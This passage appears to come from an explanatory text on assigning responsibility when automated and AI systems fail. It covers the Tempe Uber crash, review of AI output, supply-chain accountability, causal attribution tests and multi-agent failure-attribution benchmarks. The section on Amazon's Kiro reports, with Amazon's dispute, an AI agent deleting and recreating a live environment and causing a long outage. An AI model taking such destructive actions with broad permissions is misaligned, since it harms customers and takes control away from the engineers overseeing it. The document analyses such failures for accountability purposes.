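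The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, which means paying too little attention to an automated system, usually because it seldom fails. This is plausible, since she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. But fading attention that evening cannot be the whole explanation, because the streaming began about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

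Uber had reason to expect operators to use their phones, because it caught 18 of them breaking its rule against doing so between April 2017 and February 2018. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

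The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its lack of measures against complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to a poor safety culture.
- The woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.
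- Insufficient oversight of automated-vehicle testing by Arizona's transport department.

The statement of cause does not mention the braking delay or the disabled factory system, although the report criticises both in its findings. Both would fall under Uber's risk assessment.

The crash also fits the definition of a handoff failure because Uber's engineers relied on the operator for emergency braking, and she left it to the car, whether or not she believed the car would brake.

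### Who took the blame

In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The next year a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) opens with this crash. She uses *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, and blaming the person similarly protects the technology's reputation while damaging theirs.

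One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The reactor was not adequately cooled for more than 16 hours, so the operators had plenty of time but lacked the information to understand what was happening.

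Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the people who had designed the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

Several facts from Tempe support the label. Uber's engineers wrote the software, chose the delay and disabled the factory braking, and its managers removed the second person from the car. The operator was the only person to face criminal charges, even though each of these decisions left more of the work to her and the alert came too late for anyone to use.

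There are also good reasons to resist it. The operators at Three Mile Island acted on misleading instruments, but the Tempe operator had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by braking or steering. She had completed at least three weeks of training, which covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. Watching the road was her main duty, and she neglected it for much of the trip. The NTSB also criticised Uber at length, so the official investigation did not protect the technology from blame.

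The label therefore fits the criminal case better than it fits the crash. The operator was responsible for her own neglect, so the Tempe crash is not a case of a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for responsibility. But her neglect does not excuse the company, which made her its main protection against a known weakness in its software and rarely checked whether she was paying attention. Responsibility can be divided. In 2025, a Florida jury found both a driver and Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot.

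### Approving what an AI system produces

The same reasoning about time applies in offices. Suppose a reviewer must approve 400 AI-written letters to insurance customers in an eight-hour shift. That leaves 72 seconds per letter, or 63 if she takes an hour of breaks. In that time she has to read the letter, compare it with the customer's file, decide whether it is right and correct it if it is not.

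Suppose a reviewer has to review 400 letters in an eight-hour shift, and four of them contain a serious mistake. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check at most 160 letters and has to approve the other 240 at a glance or without reading them. If she picks the 160 at random and never misses an error, she will find 1.6 of the four mistakes on average. Her record will still look excellent, because even a reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time.

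Unlike the operator in Tempe, this reviewer has a time limit that her employer chose. The company could give her fewer letters or have her check only the ones where a mistake would do the most damage. The second option saves time, but somebody has to decide which letters those are, and if they choose wrongly, bad letters will go out unread.

A company could also plant errors to keep reviewers alert. Bainbridge thought artificially increasing a computer's failure rate would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the computer. In an office, the company could tell reviewers about the practice and remove the planted errors before any letter went out. It would then at least know what share of errors reviewers catch, which it can't learn from counting approved letters.

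Reviewing a machine's work can also take more effort than the machine saves. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

Software developers face a similar choice when an AI tool writes code for them. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% said they did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it (adding it to the project's recorded code). This suggests that distrust alone is not enough to make people check. However, the answers are self-reported, and even developers who always check may miss errors. SonarSource, which ran the survey, also has an interest in the result because it sells a tool that checks code.

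### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

When an AI agent can change a live system, a missed check can lead to immediate damage. Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, makes an agent called Kiro that writes and runs code. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked Kiro to an interruption at AWS two months earlier.

According to a newspaper report summarized in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* (2026), engineers allowed AWS's Kiro agent to make certain changes in mid-December. The agent deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval,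 which AWS normally required. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervening, and called the resulting outages small but entirely foreseeable.

Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the brief interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 AWS regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

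The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. TechTarget points out that Amazon, in its statement, neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. If it did, a bad choice by the agent and excessive permissions could both have contributed. Amazon is right that any tool, or a person typing commands, could do damage with the same permissions. But an engineer may still hesitate before deleting a live system, and a company cannot assume that an agent with the same permissions will stop to ask.

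Neither account specifies whether Kiro requested approval before it acted. If it did and the engineer agreed, the engineer had time to stop the deletion but may not have understood what it would do. If someone had switched off the approval request, there was no planned point for a person to step in, and the engineer would have had to notice the mistake while the agent was carrying it out. The remedy is a better explanation of what the engineer is approving in the first case and a compulsory pause in the second.

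Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems after the interruption. The Decoder thought this was hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. The new rule is weak evidence that the agent was at fault, because a company might well add a second reviewer after an engineer's mistake too. It more strongly suggests that AWS had been relying on one engineer to stop a destructive change.

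Amazon's reply does resemble a moral crumple zone, since the company cleared the AI tool and blamed a user. However, the user was one of Amazon's own engineers, whom it did not name, and it did not say in the statement who set the permissions. If someone else set them, such as an administrator, the "user error" was made by a person who may not have used Kiro that day.

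## When the work is split between teams and companies

Amazon made Kiro, employed the engineer who used it and ran the service that was interrupted, so a single company could in principle find out what happened. For many AI products, no single company is in that position. One team collects the data, another trains the model and a third builds the product, and these teams may work for different employers.

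### How dividing the work creates faults

For *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (2021), Nahar, Lewis and colleagues interviewed 45 people at 28 organisations that were building products with machine learning. Only six of the organisations were big technology companies.

Problems often began with the product team's requirements. Product teams commonly gave model teams some data and asked for high accuracy, but said little about what the product was for. One model team could not decide which data mattered because it did not know where the product would use the model. Product teams seldom asked for anything beyond accuracy and data security, so model teams generally did not feel responsible for testing speed, memory use or fairness.

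Teams could also misunderstand each other when they used the same word, since "performance" tends to mean accuracy to a data scientist and response time to a software engineer. One participant described labelling companies that worked from the same unclear specification and disagreed widely about the labels. Teams that owned data changed it without warning the teams whose models depended on it.

Model teams often said their job ended once they had delivered a model and measured its accuracy. At several organisations, the product team had no plan for testing the whole product either. The participants cited for these two attitudes worked at different organisations, so the study does not show that the two sides in any one company left this testing to each other. Some established software firms gave product testing to a quality-assurance team that had never tested a machine-learning product.

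Teams also had trouble passing on warnings. Where the product team supplied the data, the model team usually had no direct contact with the people who had collected it and little power to make demands. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any telemetry (automatic records of how a system behaves in use), and the model team could not always see it. Four participants relied on the product team to tell them about problems, while others said product teams often lacked the knowledge to give useful feedback. Separate companies can also misunderstand each other, as happened in 2026 between Irregular, which runs security tests on AI models, and its customers.

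These interviews show that such faults occur, but not how often. Nahar and colleagues spoke to only one person at each of several organisations, and they interviewed few managers and no clients.

They also did their interviews before hosted language models became common. A product team in that study might have had a colleague who had trained the model, but many teams now use a model that they had no part in training. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) reports interviews with 19 practitioners who build on existing models by writing prompts and fitting the models into products, without altering the models themselves. These practitioners have to judge qualities that are specific to their product and often hard to define.

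### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a party in a supply chain cannot see who is upstream or downstream. That point may be only one or two links away. In one of the paper's examples, a vendor sells universities exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition. A university that doesn't know Amazon is involved has no reason to ask it anything.

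Unlike the seller of a part, the supplier of an AI service keeps running the model on its own computers and can change it after the sale. According to Cobbe and colleagues, suppliers also make few checks on who their customers are or what they intend. Each side therefore has a limited view of what the other is doing.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how splitting the work between companies also divides knowledge. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how people will use it. Integrators adapt the model to the setting where harm occurs, though they are often smaller and less technically capable. The organisation that uses the product best understands the consequences of a failure, but may never hear about the model's weaknesses. A supplier might keep a risk confidential, or might not know about it. The risk might also arise only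 when several companies' technologies interact.

### An invented example: the triage product

A hospital buys a product from an integrator to help nurses decide which patients should see a doctor first. A nurse types a short note about each patient. The integrator's software tidies the text and sends it to a language model on its developer's servers. The model returns a rating from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can wait), and the hospital treats 1 and 2 as urgent.

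Nurses at this hospital write "?PE" when they suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can be fatal. The integrator's software deletes stray punctuation because an early version of the model handled it poorly, so the model receives "PE". The old model interpreted this as a clot. The developer then releases an update trained on more records in which "PE" stands for "physical examination". The new model handles medical text better overall, but it interprets the note as a record that somebody has examined the patient.

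Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 patients a week and the old model rated 200 of them urgent. Five of those 200 had notes containing "?PE", and the new model rates four of the five as able to wait. The weekly number rated urgent falls from 200 to 196. Chance alone typically moves that number by about 13, so nobody watching the total would notice.

| | Can see | Can change | Can test |
|---|---|---|---|
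| Developer | The tidied text, the rating and its own update | The model and the date of the update | The model on general medical text |
| Integrator | The nurse's note, the tidied text and the rating | The tidying software and its own instructions to the model | The product on the notes it holds, which come from other hospitals |
| Hospital | The nurse's note, the rating and the patient's diagnosis | How nurses write notes and how far they rely on the rating | The product as a whole, without seeing inside it |

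The hospital may discover that a patient with a clot waited too long. If staff enter the note again, they get the same low rating, but they cannot see the deleted question mark or the update, and they might decide that the nurse wrote too little. The integrator has both versions of the note, but a rating of 4 looks ordinary and it never learns the diagnosis. Its test notes come from hospitals where nurses write "suspected clot" in full. The developer sees only "PE", and its tests show an improvement.

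The nurses relied on the question mark, and the integrator assumed it meant nothing. That mismatch existed before the update, but it did no harm while the model happened to guess correctly.

Any of the three could repair the fault alone. The developer could teach the model both meanings, the integrator could stop deleting question marks, or the hospital could ask nurses to write the words out. But to find the fault, all three would have to work together to run last month's notes through the integrator's software and both versions of the model, then compare the ratings with the diagnoses. The same kind of replay would have caught the bank's fraud-score fault, but here the records, software and models are split among three companies, and patient confidentiality limits what they may share.

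### How long and how concentrated the chains are

Hopkins and colleagues model AI supply chains as directed graphs, in which each point is a model or dataset and an arrow runs from it to anything built with it. A party that can see only *m* links back up the chain cannot see interactions between components further back than that. For example, an integrator might adapt a model using a dataset that, unknown to the integrator, overlaps with the model's original training data. The adapted model may be overconfident on the shared cases, and the integrator would not know to check for this.

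The graph also gives a precise definition of losing control. Control is *dispersed* when suppliers can make changes that a party downstream cannot reverse by changing its own part. The triage fault does not meet this definition, since the integrator could restore the question mark. But if an update removed the model's ability to recognise clots at all, the integrator could not restore it by editing the text. Hopkins and colleagues also found that explanations of a model's decisions become less faithful as the chain gets longer or wider, so an explanation is a poor substitute for seeing the earlier links.

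Real chains are harder to measure. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and ran monthly web searches covering November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 documents. After they dropped rarely mentioned names, 4,520 organisations remained.

Following the map two steps downstream from the chip maker NVIDIA leads to 1,817 organisations, and two steps from OpenAI leads to 1,569. These counts show how quickly the chains spread, but not how many links separate a chip maker from a hospital. The map probably misses many of those links. It treats each company as a single point, so it omits handoffs between a company's own teams, and its coverage is less complete further from the big model providers.

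The same data show how unevenly companies share the connections. The last column gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same level of concentration.

| Part of the network | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ties | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 86% | 18 |
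| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as the number of organisations grows. The trend is less clear than that, because the equivalent number of equal companies also rose, which on its own would suggest that concentration was falling. The figures count reported relationships without weighting them by how much money or data passes through each. Starting the search from large model providers also makes those providers look more central. The extraction seems fairly reliable. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 were right in every field, four had sources that the researchers could not check, and one had the wrong status.

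When many products depend on one developer, a single update can reach many of them at once, and a small customer has little influence over when it comes. But a developer with thousands of customers could notice a pattern in their complaints that no single hospital would see.

### Instructions from several companies

Companies also shape a language model's behaviour with *system prompts*, standing instructions given to the model before the user's message. The developer can write one, and companies further down the chain can add their own. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) points out that each company sees only what it wrote. If the model starts treating some group unfairly, a company cannot tell whether the cause is its own prompt, another company's, or a combination.

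Suppose the triage product also writes a summary for the doctor. The developer's prompt limits summaries to 40 words, the integrator's puts current medicines first, and the hospital's requires every dose in full. If a patient with chest pain takes eight medicines, the summary reaches the word limit before it mentions the pain. If the hospital then removes its instruction, the summary includes the pain, and the hospital will probably blame itself, even though removing either of the other instructions might have worked just as well.

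Neumann and colleagues tested whether it matters where an instruction appears. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and asked for descriptions of all 50 groups. They then measured how much the negativity of each description varied with the user's group. It varied more when the group was named in the system prompt in five of the six models, and GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference. Placement also affected how models ranked cases for scarce resources. In an organ-transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients when the description of the user as "Black" moved from the user's message to the system prompt.

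The experiment shows that a model can respond differently to the same fact depending on which layer contains it. It did not combine prompts from several companies, and the researchers could not see the developers' own prompts. The claim that nobody can trace a combined effect therefore rests on which layers each party can see. That claim is a little too strong, because a company can vary its own prompt and observe the effect, although this test will not reveal what the other layers contain.

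### What separation is good for

Most hospitals could not train a language model themselves, so they depend on specialists. Splitting the work can also bring in people who do not share the builder's assumptions. An integrator that depends on a supplier's model has a reason to test it and may find mistakes the supplier's staff missed.

Keeping all the work in one company doesn't remove the boundaries either. The bad list behind Cloudflare's outage came from inside the company. In the interviews by Nahar and colleagues, model teams that wanted data from another team in the same organisation almost never got an agreement on its format, quality or quantity. One model team struggled to get help from the data-warehouse team because the benefit to the business was hard to measure. Model teams that hired an outside data supplier could set expectations and were noticeably more satisfied, although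 vague instructions still caused trouble.

A paying customer can therefore have more influence than a colleague. That advantage shrinks when the supplier is one of a few large model developers. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that moving an application built around one model's quirks to another model can be expensive. An integrated firm also has an advantage, because someone senior can order both teams to open their records.

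### Owners, agreements and notice of changes

One remedy is to name an owner for each part and for the whole. In the triage example, the owner of the whole would be someone with the authority to arrange the joint replay. *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) recommends documents for the system, each subsystem and each component, with owners who approve them, a record of changes, and terms that every role understands. The study did not test this proposal. Following it also takes time, and one person quoted in the study said there were four machine-learning scientists for every software engineer, which left the engineers little time to help.

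A written interface agreement sets out what each side will supply and what the other may rely on. It can cover only what the people writing it think of, so an agreement for the triage product might specify the length of a note and the range of the ratings without mentioning question marks. Even a correct agreement, like the Mars Climate Orbiter's, does little good if nobody tests the software against it. An agreement is much more useful if it comes with shared test cases, including real notes from the hospital. Some laws also impose duties on companies along the chain, but they are unlikely to cover details like these.

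The evidence that owners and agreements work comes mostly from practitioners' own accounts. Nahar and colleagues report that better teams defined responsibilities more carefully and documented the interfaces between them. Participants also said formal requirements documents helped teams understand one another. Big technology companies tended to have clearer responsibilities, but they also have more money and staff, so the documents may explain only part of the difference between teams. The study did not count failures before and after a team adopted these practices.

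There is even less direct evidence for giving notice of model changes, though some of the same participants recommended announcing changes to data and infrastructure in advance. In the triage example, notice would supply one of the missing pieces. But the developer would notify the integrator, and the hospital would learn of the update only if the integrator passed the notice on. The developer would also probably describe the update as an improvement on medical text, which is true but gives no hint of the problem. The notice is useful only if it arrives while the integrator can still compare the old and new versions on the hospital's notes.

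## Tests for which part caused a failure

Even if the three companies behind the triage product pooled their records and found out everything that happened, they could still disagree about whether the nurse's abbreviation, the deleted question mark or the new model's reading of "PE" caused the patient's wait. Several tests exist for settling such disputes, but they can give different answers on the same facts.

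### The but-for test

The *but-for test* counts an event as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The deleted question mark counts as a cause, assuming the new model would have interpreted "?PE" correctly. The update counts because the old model interpreted "PE" as a clot. The abbreviation also counts, because neither model would have misread "suspected clot".

When several faults were jointly necessary, as here, the test counts all of them as causes. That helps with repair, since removing any one of them would have prevented the harm, but it doesn't help anyone who has to pick one. The list of causes also has no natural end. It would include the hospital's purchase of the product, since the patient would not have waited without it, though nobody would call the purchase a fault.

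The opposite problem arises when either of two faults was enough to cause the failure. Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application if it fails either an income check or an address check. The income check reads a blank field as zero, the address check uses an old list of streets, and one applicant fails both. If only one check had worked, the other would still have led to her rejection. The but-for test therefore counts neither fault as a cause, even though they were the only faults. An engineer can make the same mistake by repairing one check, resubmitting the application, seeing another rejection and concluding that that check had been fine.

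### Actual causation

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of *actual causation* that deals with such cases. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) uses a later version of it to audit groups of AI agents and robots. In that version, a set of factors is a cause if changing the whole set, with some other facts held as they really were, would have removed the harm, and changing a smaller set would not have. For the rejected loan, the two faulty checks together are the cause, and each is a part of it.

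Holding facts fixed matters when one fault causes the damage before another can. Suppose a faulty script deletes a database at 9:00, and a second faulty script tries to delete the same database at 9:05 but finds nothing there. The first script fails the but-for test, because without it the second would have deleted the database. But the second script in fact deleted nothing. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and removes the first script, the database survives, so the first script is the cause. Holding facts fixed in a similar way doesn't make the second script a cause. Du and Chen's method reaches the same result more directly. It first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome, and only then considers what might have happened instead.

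Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the definition into a number, the *degree of responsibility*:

degree = 1 ÷ (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the factor becomes decisive. A but-for cause needs none, so its degree is 1. In the loan example, each faulty check becomes decisive once somebody repairs the other, so k is 1 and the degree is 1/2. If an applicant had failed ten checks, all of them faulty, each fault would have a degree of 1/10. Despite its name, the number measures only causation, not who should have prevented the harm.

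### One example, two sets of numbers

A retailer's pricing model drops a zero from a price (fault A). The web shop should reject implausible prices, but its check is switched off (fault B). The newsletter software has a similar check, which is also switched off (fault C). The wrong price reaches customers if A occurs with B, C, or both, and in this case all three occur.

| Fault | But-for cause? | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
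|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model drops a zero | Yes | 1 | 2/3 |
| B: the web shop's check is off | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| C: the newsletter's check is off | No | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The degrees follow from the formula. Correcting A alone prevents the harm. Correcting B prevents it only if C is also corrected, and vice versa, so B and C each require one other change.

The last column uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains of a joint venture. It adds the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each fault a share equal to the fraction of orders in which adding it causes the harm. Three faults can be added in six orders. In the order A, B, C, adding B causes the harm, and in the order A, C, B, adding C does. In the other four orders, A is added after at least one of the others, and adding A causes the harm. A therefore gets 4/6, and B and C get 1/6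 each.

The numbers differ because the two methods measure different things. The degree measures how close each fault, taken separately, came to being decisive, so the degrees need not add up to a fixed total (here they add up to 2). Du and Chen stress that a degree is not a share. Shapley's method divides a fixed total, so adding a fault usually reduces the others' shares. If three faults were all necessary, each would have a degree of 1 but a share of 1/3.

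Shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the events. Suppose the log records fault A as two steps, a wrong calculation and a failure to round the result, and both were necessary. Each step then gets 5/12, so the pricing model's total rises from 2/3 to 5/6, while B and C fall to 1/12 each, even though only the record of the accident has changed. The degrees stay the same, and Du and Chen prove that in their method a party cannot change its degree by spreading its output over more messages.

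Neither number measures blame. Suppose a manager who knew the risk turned off the newsletter's check to save time, while a power cut disabled the web shop's check. B and C would still have equal degrees and equal shares. Du and Chen therefore report causation as one of four findings, along with whether a party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, and what harm resulted. A party can breach its duty without affecting the outcome, or follow every rule and still be a but-for cause.

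### Which step of an agent's run failed

Since 2025, researchers have tried to automate a narrower version of this task for multi-agent AI systems. The MAST taxonomy classifies failures by type, but a developer repairing a system also needs to know where in the trace the run went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that much of the later work uses. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ be the recorded run, and let τ(i, t) be the run that follows if agent i's mistake at step t is replaced by a correct action. Then:

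Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

The *decisive error* is the pair (i, t) with the smallest t for which Δ(i, t) = 1, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. This definition applies the but-for test to one step at a time. If the failure required several mistakes together, the earliest is the decisive error. If either of two mistakes was enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not prevent it, so no step qualifies.

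Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a rival definition, which amounts to a point of no return:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails

The two definitions can select different steps in the same run. In this invented example, five agents calculate how much water a tank holds.

| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step rescue the run? | Can the run still succeed afterwards? |
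|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planner asks for the tank's dimensions in metres | There is nothing to correct | Yes |
| 2 | A search agent finds a depth of 10 feet and passes on "10 metres" | Yes | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 3 | A calculating agent works out the volume from the figures it received | There is nothing to correct | Yes, if the checker notices |
| 4 | A checker, whose job is to compare the figures with their source, approves them | Yes | No |
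| 5 | A writing agent sends the answer | There is nothing to correct | No |

The decisive error is at step 2 because that is the earliest correctable mistake. The checker could still have saved the run until step 4, which is the point of no return.

Chen and colleagues reason that a system can still recover from a mistake until the component responsible for catching it fails to do so. Their rule is also useful in practice, because designers who include an agent to catch invented facts already expect such errors and need to know why the check failed. The drawback is that adding a checker shifts the attributed failure from the agent that made the mistake to the agent that missed it. Under the same rule, the Tempe crash would be attributed to the test car's operator rather than to the software that misidentified the pedestrian.

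Taken literally, the rule also implies that the run was not lost until the very end, because a language model can write almost anything and the writing agent at step 5 had a tiny chance of correcting the error. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking which component was explicitly responsible for the correction. This works only if someone has assigned that responsibility, and in many handoff failures no one has.

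Both definitions also select a single step, which suits a component failure better than a handoff failure. Suppose the search agent left unit conversion to the checker, while the checker assumed that the search agent had already done it. Explaining the failure would then require both step 2 and step 4.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule for runs in which no single correction is enough. The rule is to choose the correction that would reduce the failure most. In one case, three agents had to find a character missing from a short program. At step 8 one agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language's commands, at step 9 another passed them on unchecked, and at step 12 a third made up a solution. The system answered "k", but the right answer was a backtick. According to the paper, correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped without fully solving the problem,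 while correcting step 12 would have helped most.

To measure how much each correction helps, their method corrects the steps in the order they occurred. After each correction, a language model estimates the resulting answer, and the method scores how similar in meaning that answer is to the right one. A step's score is the improvement its correction adds once all earlier steps have been corrected. This resembles Shapley's method but uses only one order of corrections instead of all possible orders, so the timing of a fault affects its score. Similarity in meaning is also an odd measure when the right answer is a single punctuation mark.

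### The Who&When experiments

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models could find decisive errors. It contains 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions requiring research on the web or in files. A program assembled all but one of the systems, creating a team of agents for each question. The other, Magentic-One, is a hand-built system with five specialised agents. According to later studies, 126 of the runs come from the automatically assembled systems and 58 from Magentic-One. The Magentic-One runs average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the others.

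Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took them 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, partly because they had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed some information or the site had never contained it.

Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of using a language model as a judge:

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole trace and names an agent and a step.
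- *Step by step*: the model reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
- *Binary search*: the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

The best results were 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. On the hand-built system, the best accuracy for naming the step was 8.77%. The agent is easier to identify because there are fewer agents than steps, and a judge can name the right agent for the wrong reason.

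### What has raised the scores

Later methods do better on the same data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* that earlier judges read a trace as one long text, although a step may depend on something that happened twenty steps before. Their method, CHIEF, divides the run into subtasks and records which step used which earlier result. It then writes criteria for each subtask, works backwards to find the subtasks that failed them, and narrows the search to an agent and then a step. Finally, it sets aside errors that repeat an earlier one or that a later step corrected.

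Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their method, EMFA, starts where the failure becomes visible, traces the information back to its sources, and marks where errors entered, spread or disappeared. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. EMFA narrows the search to at most four candidate steps, then uses a language model to judge which repair would have made the run succeed.

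Liao and colleagues compiled the following percentages of correct answers on the Who&When benchmark when the judge is not given the right answer to the original question.

| Method | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system | Agent, automatic systems | Step, automatic systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| All at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
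| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The gap between the simple judges and the two graph-based methods is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between CHIEF and EMFA is not. On the hand-built system, EMFA's lead of 3.45 points in step-level accuracy amounts to two runs out of 58. Wang, Wu and colleagues themselves report 52% step-level accuracy for CHIEF on the automatic systems, which is higher than EMFA's score, perhaps because their headline figure comes from tests in which the judge knew the right answer.

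Tests with parts of EMFA removed suggest that much of its accuracy comes from its structure. When Liao and colleagues had a language model choose the candidates directly, step-level accuracy on the automatic systems fell from 50% to 29%. When they instead removed the search for loops, it fell to 33%.

Better language models help too. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several 2026 models on traces from Who&When with no special method. On runs from the automatic systems, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52% of the time and Opus 5 51%. On runs from the hand-built system, Opus 4.8 did best at 39%, while small open models scored between 0% and 11%. These scores are not directly comparable with EMFA's, though they look as good, because the percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 runs,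 about half of each group. With 28 runs, a single answer changes the score by 3.6 points.

Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to find the failing step from a small model's internal activity. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the probe found the right step in 48% of the automatic systems' runs, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that small models hold information about the failing step that their answers don't reveal. But part of the gap could come from patterns in the labels. The probe learned from labelled runs, so it might have picked up, for example, where in a trace the labelled step tends to fall. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, deliberately include a step's position as an input to their small trained model. It beat the language-model judges in their tests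 and took 0.61 seconds per run on the automatic systems, compared with 2.92 for the fastest judge.

Fuller traces make it easier to identify which part caused a failure. Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. Chen and colleagues analysed its 184 cases and concluded that in at least 21% of them a developer could not reliably attribute the failure from the outputs alone. They then built TraceElephant, a dataset of 220 failed runs of three systems that includes each component's instructions, the messages it could see and the system's configuration. A judge that could look things up in the full trace found the right component 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. With outputs only, the same judge scored 54% and 17% on the same runs and labels. The 30% is not comparable with EMFA's 33%, because TraceElephant uses other runs and defines the failing step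 as the point of no return.

This result may be the most useful one for handoff failures, because an investigator who sees only outputs can't tell whether an agent ignored a warning or never received it.

Other researchers allow for more than one agent being at fault. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure as a list of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and kinds of error. On a dataset called TracerTraj, its trained model identified the right agent 81% of the time and the right step 63% of the time, compared with 75% and 53% for StepFinder on the same runs. But each answer in that test was still one main agent and one main step, so these scores don't show that the more detailed labels helped. *POIROT* (2026) introduces a stricter test, built on a rehabilitation system and a trading system, in which an answer is correct only if it identifies exactly the right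 set of faulty agents. Even a better method could well score lower on such a test than on Who&When.

### Disputed labels

All these scores measure agreement with labels, and the people who write the labels are often unsure. In Who&When, each of the three experts was unsure about 15% to 30% of the failures. They discussed those cases until they agreed, but the agreed labels may still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also describe the experts as choosing the most severe of several mistakes, although the formula specifies the earliest decisive one.

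When the annotators of TraceElephant first worked independently, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect. Language models also disagree. *ReCast* (2026) used three models from different companies to label 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and people had to review the remaining 384. A method may score well against labels like these simply because it shares the models' biases.

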